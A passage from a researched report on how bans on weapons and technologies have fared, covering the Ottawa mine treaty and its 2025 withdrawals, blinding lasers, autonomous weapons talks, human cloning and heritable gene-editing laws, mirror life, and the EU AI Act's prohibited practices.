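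Criminal laws based on a purpose test can also be too broad. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the chemical convention after she spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn to her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case.

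### What the ban achieved

Prior (2026) stresses in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that no independent body can inspect any of the convention's 189 members. Guthrie accepts this weakness but gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons never becoming as widespread as many people had feared.

It is hard to know how much the ban restrained states, because Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons also applied to other armies. But the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all thought the weapons worth having, so doubts about their military value cannot fully explain why other states went without them. The ban also made a programme less useful and riskier, because it had to be kept secret. A government that hides its weapons cannot use them to deter an enemy, and it relies on thousands of employees to keep quiet, any of whom might defect, as Pasechnik did.

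The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against the ban. The Soviet programme grew most after 1972, when the United States had given up its biological weapons, and the treaty may have made cheating more attractive by leaving the Soviet Union as the only major power with them. Soviet leaders nonetheless kept the programme secret and blamed the deaths at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, whereas they paraded their nuclear missiles through Moscow. In the 1990s, newly independent Kazakhstan let the United States pay to dismantle the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

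## Anti-personnel mines: restrictions, a ban and withdrawals

Most generals doubted that biological weapons would help them win a battle, but in the 1970s nearly every army used anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Governments first agreed on rules for laying these mines, and most later agreed to ban them. In 2025 five European states began to withdraw from the ban.

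### The rules of 1980 and 1996

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 as a framework for separate protocols on particular weapons. Protocol II dealt with mines. An army could lay mines by hand in a town or village only if ground fighting was under way or imminent there, if the mines were on or near an enemy military target, or if it protected civilians with measures such as warning signs, sentries or fences. It had to record the location of every minefield it planned in advance, but only had to "endeavour" to record the others.

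These rules did little for the people most at risk. The protocol covered wars between states and some wars against colonial rule, but the worst-mined countries, such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, had fought long civil wars. It included no inspections and no limits on production. Fewer than sixty states had joined by 1995. Even an army that meant to obey was unlikely to draw accurate maps of its minefields under fire.

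In May 1996 the parties extended the protocol to civil wars and made the rules stricter. Every anti-personnel mine now had to contain enough metal for a detector to find it, the equivalent of eight grams of iron. An army could still lay long-lived mines if it fenced, marked and guarded the minefield. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves. No more than one in ten could remain after 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain on the ground after a month. No more than ten of those should still work after four months, but a farmer could not tell which ones.

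Campaigners judged the amendment a failure. It treated the mine as a legitimate weapon and favoured rich armies that could afford self-destructing mines. It also let governments put off meeting the new technical standards for nine years. The conference worked by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban, although about forty governments supported one by the end.

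### Surgeons, survivors and willing states

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, according to its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They included Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and an American veterans' foundation, and they had seen in their work how mines harmed people living among them.

Some of the campaign's best evidence came from surgeons. Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (1991), studied 757 patients at two Red Cross hospitals and found three patterns of injury. People who stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg at once and needed the most blood and operating time. People near a mine that someone else had set off had fragment wounds, often in the head, chest or abdomen. People who had picked up a mine had severe injuries to the hands and face. A blast mine drives soil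 and pieces of shoe deep into the leg, so surgeons often have to amputate well above the visible wound.

Survivors also campaigned for the ban. Tun Channareth, a former Cambodian soldier who had lost both legs to a mine in 1982, helped accept the campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. The campaign closely fits Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that norms against bodily harm spread well when the chain from cause to injury is short.

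The campaign also had to answer the claim that armies needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, which examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and concluded that the mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. The Red Cross already wanted a ban, but the study was harder for defence ministries to dismiss because a former British brigadier wrote it and several other officers endorsed it.

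Canada then took the negotiations out of the consensus forum. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote a draft. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully in the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, where they could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote.

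At Oslo, the United States demanded a nine-year delay, a right to withdraw in wartime if a party was attacked, and an exception for Korea, where mines help guard the border with the North. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December without the United States. In a forum that required consensus, the United States could have blocked the treaty or obtained these concessions.

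### The Ottawa Convention and its record

Each party promises never "under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, although it can ask for more time to clear land. It may keep a few mines for training. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so mines that vehicles set off or that soldiers detonate by remote control remain lawful.

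The treaty has no inspection body. Parties report on their own compliance, and the campaign publishes an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*, to try to hold governments to account. A party can also ask another to explain a suspected violation. Thailand did so in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers near the Cambodian border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

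According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have stocks. The treaty had 166 parties in late 2025. Five have left since then and Lebanon has joined, so it now has 162. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) counts 35 states outside it, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

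Several of these outsiders, including Russia, India and the United States, accept the amended protocol of 1996. That protocol, whose rules campaigners dismissed, is the main mine treaty that applies to them. The ban seems to have influenced even states that never joined it. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and apparently did not resume until November 2024, when it announced a transfer to Ukraine. But in 2025 the Trump administration removed earlier limits on American mine use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

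Mine casualties fell substantially before rising again. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 24,000 people a year. *Landmine Monitor* recorded fewer than 4,000 casualties in 2013, but it counts only documented cases, so the difference in method may explain part of the drop. It recorded 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the 2025 total, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

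These totals are a poor measure of whether the ban is working, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and the two worst-affected countries never joined. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the 2025 high to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Myanmar had the most casualties, but its count fell from 2,029 to 1,891. Syria's rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as refugees returned to mined land. That rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase of 650. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are more worrying for the treaty, because they tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540.

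### Five withdrawals and a suspension

A party may leave the treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal together on 27 June 2025. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

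The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended withdrawal in March 2025. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. He said Finland faced no immediate threat but had a long border with Russia, which was not a party to the treaty. He also promised Finland would not use the mines in peacetime.

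Some of these countries' commanders had recently advised against leaving the treaty. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that more modern weapons could do the same job, and that soldiers would have to watch a minefield day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that the country could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish forces had written in 2022 that anti-personnel mines were not a critical capability. The militaries may have changed their minds, since the war in Ukraine had shown that minefields could hold up an advancing army. But much of that delay came from anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

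The treaty's defenders replied that a rule for wartime is of little use if governments abandon it when war looks likely. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the long-term danger to civilians far outweighed any military advantage. The president of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against mines was starting to break down. These arguments are strongest on the harm to civilians, but they do not settle whether mines would help a small army delay a Russian invasion.

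Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. But only Russia's neighbours have withdrawn, and one neighbour, Norway, has stayed in the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended, which the treaty does not provide for. An explanatory note to the Ukrainian bill cited a general rule in the law of treaties, which sometimes lets a state out of an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine had joined the treaty relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to use force against it, and Russia had since invaded. The Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman argued that the UN Charter guarantees a right of self-defence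 and that Russia follows no rules, as reported in Цензор.НЕТ's *Тихий про відмову від зобов'язань за Оттавською конвенцією*.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. That claim is too strong, because the article it cites only leaves open what happens to a treaty when war breaks out. The campaign's better argument is that an invasion cannot be an unforeseen change for a treaty written to apply in war. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that several states filed objections, and Krone's *Landminen-NGO kritisiert Ukraine für Verteidigung* (2026) reports that the other parties rejected the suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use the mines, including 3D-printed ones that it drops from drones.

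The clause therefore let five countries at peace withdraw to prepare for a possible invasion, but it did not let Ukraine withdraw while fighting one. The drafters included this rule because otherwise any party could drop the ban just when its soldiers wanted mines. But the other parties have no practical way to hold Ukraine to the ban, and few governments want to punish a country that is defending itself.

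### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them widely. They adopted the ban in October 1995 as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, during the same review that produced the weak mine rules. The protocol forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making them. It also does not cover blindness that other military lasers, such as rangefinders, cause by accident.

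Sceptics say that armies gave up little when states banned blinding lasers. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) that armies had other ways to do what these lasers did, whereas autonomous weapons offer distinctive advantages and some are already in use. The protocol's exceptions support her view, because they let armies keep nearly every laser they valued.

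Blinding laser weapons did have some prospective buyers. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes from two or three kilometres away, and the Pentagon was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that October. The ban on blinding lasers stopped work that was close to producing weapons, but no army had yet trained with them or planned around them. By contrast, armies had relied on anti-personnel mines for decades, and some governments wanted mines back when they felt threatened.

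### Autonomous weapons after the review of 2026

Since 2014 the parties to the same convention have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The Red Cross has described mines as a rudimentary example, because the victim sets them off. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that newer systems use sensors and target profiles, so the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

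A group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference of 16–20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on the conference to give negotiators one year to turn those elements into a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedure, and delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

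They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call at the UN in October to negotiate an instrument. Any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

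Some observers and former military officers therefore suggest that willing states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did with mines. That would remove the veto, but the benefits would be less certain than they were for mines. Clearing its own minefields makes a country's farmers safer even if Russia and the United States never sign, whereas giving up autonomous weapons doesn't protect a country from neighbours that keep them. The same problem arises in the rivalry over advanced AI. A treaty among willing states could still discourage sales and make the weapons less respectable, as the mine ban did for a time in the United States, but the three governments that opposed binding rules in Geneva would remain free to build and use them.

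## Human cloning and inherited gene editing: banned before use

Most laws against human cloning date from a time when the main evidence that anyone could do it was a single cloned sheep. Human cloning was then much further from use than blinding lasers, which were close to production when governments banned them.

### Dolly and the first bans

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had produced a lamb, Dolly, from an udder cell of an adult ewe. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from another sheep's egg, then used electric pulses to fuse the egg with the udder cell and start it dividing. A third ewe carried the embryo. Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the team had fused 277 eggs to produce her.

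President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks. In January 1998 nineteen European states signed a protocol prohibiting human cloning. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 had already made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. Japan banned it in 2000 with a maximum of ten years, and France in 2004 with a maximum of thirty.

Legislators could easily defend these laws on safety alone. If cloning worked as badly in humans as in sheep, a clinic would need hundreds of eggs and many failed pregnancies for each birth, and some of the children might be ill. The laws also did not force any existing business to close. A few people did want to try cloning. In 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori said he would clone a baby for an infertile couple. In December 2002 a company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have cloned one, but neither it nor Antinori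 produced any proof.

Reproductive cloning means placing a cloned embryo in a womb to produce a child. Scientists also wanted to use the technique for research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning. This means taking stem cells from a cloned embryo, which destroys the embryo. They hoped to grow the cells into replacement tissue that would match a patient's own. Almost all the political trouble came from research cloning.

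### Nineteen days in Britain

British ministers thought the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 already banned human cloning. It required a licence to create or use an embryo outside the body, and the licensing authority would refuse any application to clone a child. The Act also prohibited outright one method of cloning, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, but Wilmut's team had replaced the nucleus of an egg. The Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and a cloned egg is never fertilised.

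The ProLife Alliance, a small political party, took this point to court after ministers allowed research on cloned embryos in early 2001. On 15 November, Mr Justice Crane ruled that the Act did not cover such embryos. Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* explains that the ruling removed both the legal basis for research cloning and the means of prohibiting reproductive cloning. The Alliance hoped Parliament would respond by banning both kinds of cloning.

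Parliament banned only reproductive cloning. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling. According to the UK Government's explanatory notes, the Act made it a crime to place in a woman's womb a human embryo "created other than by fertilisation". The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and an unlimited fine. A prosecutor would have to prove how the embryo was made and that the defendant placed it in a womb, which is much easier than proving what someone with anthrax meant to do with it.

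The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's decision in January 2002, so the gap turned out not to exist. Dyer's *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* reports that the judges thought they could "strain" the words of a statute where necessary to achieve Parliament's purpose. The House of Lords agreed with them in 2003, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that covers fertility and genetics. Ministers could not have counted on this in November 2001, and the emergency Act harmed nobody.

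In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a rule that a clinic may place in a woman only a "permitted embryo", which comes from an egg and a sperm whose DNA nobody has altered. This works better than the 1990 law, which described cloning as its drafters knew it and missed the next method. Because the 2008 law lists what is allowed, a new technique is illegal until Parliament permits it. In 2015 Parliament let clinics replace an egg's faulty mitochondria, small structures with a little DNA of their own, with a donor's. Daughters born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025.

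### The United Nations and research cloning

Every government at the United Nations agreed that states should ban reproductive cloning, according to VOA. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and many mainly Catholic countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. They objected to the narrower version because a treaty that banned only the implanting of cloned embryos would implicitly allow scientists to make and destroy them. Britain, which had just legalised research cloning, would not sign a total ban.

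Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) notes that the countries in favour of a total ban on human cloning always had more votes, but never enough for a broad consensus or a binding treaty. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. A year later the two sides gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration.

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports that another 36 members were absent, so only 44 per cent of the membership voted for it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that many Islamic countries abstained because there was no consensus on research cloning. The text asks states to prohibit all human cloning "in as much as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human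 life, so a government that saw no such conflict in research cloning could read the text as permitting it. Britain still voted against the declaration because its delegate thought the reference to "human life" could imply a total ban. According to the United Nations record of the debate, he blamed the "intransigence" of the other side for the loss of a treaty on reproductive cloning.

He had a point, though Britain was just as unwilling to give way on research. Supporters of a total cloning ban never dropped their demand, unlike the Soviet Union, which had eventually dropped its demand for a wider ban in the biological weapons talks. The same dispute blocked legislation in Washington, where the House of Representatives passed a total ban in 2001 and 2003 but the Senate never voted on it. The United States still has no federal statute making reproductive cloning a crime. So far this has mattered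 little, since there is no credible report of a cloned child anywhere.

### He Jiankui and the Chinese law

Inherited gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Ordinary gene therapy changes some of a patient's cells, and the change ends with the patient. European states agreed to ban inherited changes in a convention on biomedicine that opened for signature in April 1997, fifteen years before scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee also opposed inherited changes, because it said they would endanger human dignity and "renew eugenics" (UN News (2015)).

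In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls became known as Lulu and Nana (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls gained little from the editing. He's own data showed that neither girl had the natural mutation that protects some Europeans, and that different cells in the same child probably carried different edits. Unedited cells could still be infected, so he had exposed the girls to unknown risks without reliably protecting them.

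China's 2003 health ministry guidelines already forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. The court found that the group had forged its ethical approval. The charge applied because none of the three was a qualified doctor, and it might have failed against someone who was.

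An amendment to China's criminal law, in force since March 2021, removed that weakness by making it a crime for anyone to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Offenders can go to prison for up to three years in a serious case and up to seven in an especially serious one. Criminalizing the act itself mattered more than the longer maximum, which exceeds He's sentence by only four years.

Most countries with a policy on the subject had reached the same position by then. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 of the 106 countries it examined prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. However, some of the prohibitions were guidelines, similar to those He Jiankui had ignored.

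### The American funding rider

The United States relies on a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law. The rider first appeared in December 2015 in the law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medical product is safe enough to test on people.

Under American drug law, a company that wants to run a trial applies to the FDA and may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only refused to pay for reviews, a trial might have started by default while officials were unable to read the application. The rider therefore forbids the agency to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with an inheritable modification, and it treats the application as never received, so the thirty days never begin. Anyone who went ahead regardless would be using an unapproved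 product, which is a crime.

But the rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so its supporters have to get it into a new bill every year, whereas a criminal statute stays in force unless majorities in both chambers vote to repeal it. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, and the full committee put it back within two weeks. Congress passed the spending law for fiscal 2026, *Public Law 119-37* (2025), six weeks after the fiscal year began. The House bill for fiscal 2027 includes the restriction as section 734, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

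If Congress dropped the rider, the country would move from a ban on inherited gene editing back to regulation. The FDA could review applications again and could still refuse them on safety grounds.

The rider does not stop companies from editing embryos in a laboratory. Since 1996 another rider has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so private investors are likely to fund the research into whether editing is safe. The FDA also has little power over pregnancies that begin abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, revealed that he had replaced the mitochondria in an embryo made in the United States and transferred it to the patient in Mexico, where the FDA had no authority.

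### Companies and the call for a moratorium

Investors began to put money into embryo editing in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that hope to work in the field: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive raised about $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

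NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos with a disease-causing mutation and test whether newer editing tools can correct it. Tie hopes to collect enough data to convince Congress to lift the rider. She argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it.

Nicole and Asaf Ezra have donated to Origin and invested in the company. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was thirteen. The couple could already avoid passing on the condition by testing embryos and using only healthy ones, which is the main reason critics think editing has few medical uses. On average, half of a couple's embryos should be free of a mutation like hers. But after several rounds of treatment the Ezras had found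 one healthy embryo, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing could give a couple like them more embryos to try, though it would not help prevent a miscarriage.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on inherited gene editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They argued that nobody has shown that inherited editing is safe, that it has few uses while other treatments are improving quickly, and that there is no ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025) repeated the call in November in response to reports about the startups. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith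 and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026.

The call has no legal force, according to Progress Educational Trust's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, although the groups that issued it hope to guide national legislatures. They also have a commercial interest in it, because their members develop gene therapies for living patients, and a baby injured by germline editing could turn the public against the whole field. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, told NPR that a company in a hurry might make a mistake and set the field back. This interest makes the scientists' restraint more dependable for now, but a company that edits only embryos has less reason to hold back.

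### Mirror life

Scientists have also asked governments to stop work on mirror life, which does not exist yet. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that a mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one by small steps, because every molecule would have to switch at once. A laboratory might build a mirror bacterium by assembling its parts.

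In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria would probably not attack it, and most antibiotics would not work. It would find less to eat, since many nutrients would have the wrong shape, but the group argued in a 299-page technical report that it could still survive. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that these are extrapolations, some of which nobody could confirm without building the organism. That uncertainty is a good reason not to build it, especially when the benefits are so small. The main practical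 use of mirror bacteria would be to make mirror molecules for medicines, and WHO expects chemists to be able to make enough of those without bacteria.

Several members of the group had wanted to build mirror organisms themselves. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up once she understood the risks. Nobody at a 2025 conference argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to slides published by the National Academies.

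Institutions have mostly issued advice since then. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

The United States went further in July 2026, when it issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal agencies from funding a category of research that includes the creation of mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to report such work can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report any privately funded work of this kind. A laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new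 statute.

It is harder to decide how early research should stop. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), the record of an expert meeting, separates mirror molecules, which are useful and cannot reproduce, from anything that copies itself. The mirror ribosome falls between the two. Cells use ribosomes to build proteins, so a mirror ribosome could produce mirror medicines, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to prohibit it as a precursor, though The Straits Times reports that there is no consensus. Work on ordinary molecules can also bring mirror life closer. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built a synthetic cell from non-living parts, and it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Most estimates put mirror life at least ten years away, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that powerful AI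 could shorten that considerably.

### Why agreement came early

Governments found it easy to ban these technologies partly because few people wanted them. There was no market for cloned children, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes mirror life as a small field with little funding. Agreement broke down over related techniques that people valued, such as stem cells from cloned embryos and now mirror ribosomes. Inherited gene editing is also becoming harder to ban because it now has investors and hopeful patients.

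Moral objection was strongest against cloning. In a Gallup poll in May 2001, 88 per cent of Americans called human cloning morally wrong. Gene editing does not provoke the same reaction if its purpose is medical. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, 72 per cent considered it appropriate for treating a serious disease present at birth, and 19 per cent for making the baby more intelligent. Many people also objected to in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and the healthy babies that followed did more to win them over than arguments did. Public opinion of editing might improve in the same way if an edited child is healthy, but the birth of a sick one could turn people against it for a generation.

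Scientists' restraint delayed all three technologies, but they have a poor record of enforcing it on each other. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans before his announcement, and at least one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, knew that a woman was pregnant. Some told He they disapproved, but none warned the public. The story came out when a journalist found the trial in a Chinese medical registry.

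## AI practices banned in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, which hardly existed in Europe, but it also bans products that companies were already selling, such as software marketed as able to read employees' emotions. By contrast, governments banned human cloning before anyone could do it.

The EU AI Act sorts AI by risk. Companies that use most systems, such as spam filters, have almost no duties beyond helping staff learn about AI. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and must mark synthetic images. High-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, need documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the highest risk category. According to *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025), nobody can use these practices without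 endangering fundamental rights.

The Article 5 bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The main high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The bans could start without them, so the EU is prohibiting the worst uses of AI almost three years before it regulates most of the other risky ones. Britain, by contrast, regulated white phosphorus matches and asbestos before it banned them.

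The table shows the eight original bans and some of what each leaves lawful. *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (Malay Mail, 2025) lists the bans with examples.

| Banned practice | What stays lawful |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary advertising and persuasion |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm | Products for these groups that do not distort their behaviour |
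| Social scoring | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile or personality alone | Helping officers assess verifiable facts about a crime |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Searching for pictures of one particular person |
| Reading emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring traits such as politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully collected biometric data |
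| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three listed situations |

According to the law firm Freshfields, an authority enforcing the ban on social scoring must show that a system evaluated or classified people over time using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and that the result led to worse treatment. That treatment must also be out of proportion to the behaviour, or occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A welfare office that flagged claimants as likely fraudsters because of years of social media posts would probably break the rule. A bank that refused a loan because the applicant had missed earlier repayments would not, since the data are relevant and the refusal is proportionate. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, applied this ban only to public authorities, but the final Act also covers companies.

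### Live facial recognition

The police ban covers "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. This usually means software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database and identifies them almost at once. The clause forbids only its use for law enforcement, so companies can still build and sell the software.

Police may use it where strictly necessary in three situations:

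- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of sixteen listed offences, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The listed offences range from murder and terrorism to drug trafficking and environmental crime.

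Each country must first pass a law that allows such use. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Recital 35* explains that a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data, according to the passage reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX. Nobody may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the software's output.

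Suppose detectives want to find an armed robber by scanning a railway station. They may use the system only to confirm that suspect's identity, but the cameras have to scan every passenger to pick him out. The exception therefore exposes thousands of innocent people to the surveillance the ban is supposed to prevent.

The ban on live biometric identification has another large gap, which is that it does not cover recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live identification from identification in stored footage. Detectives who run the same software on yesterday's recording are using a high-risk system, which the Act regulates but does not ban.

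In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit live biometric identification in public places without exceptions. National governments wanted to keep exceptions for the police, and got them back in three days of talks that December. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes the resulting agreement as a departure from Parliament's vote. The Commission's 2021 draft already had three similar exceptions, with a longer list of offences and a threshold of three years instead of four. The final ban is therefore far narrower than Parliament's version, but somewhat stricter than the Commission's.

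### Intimate images and child abuse material

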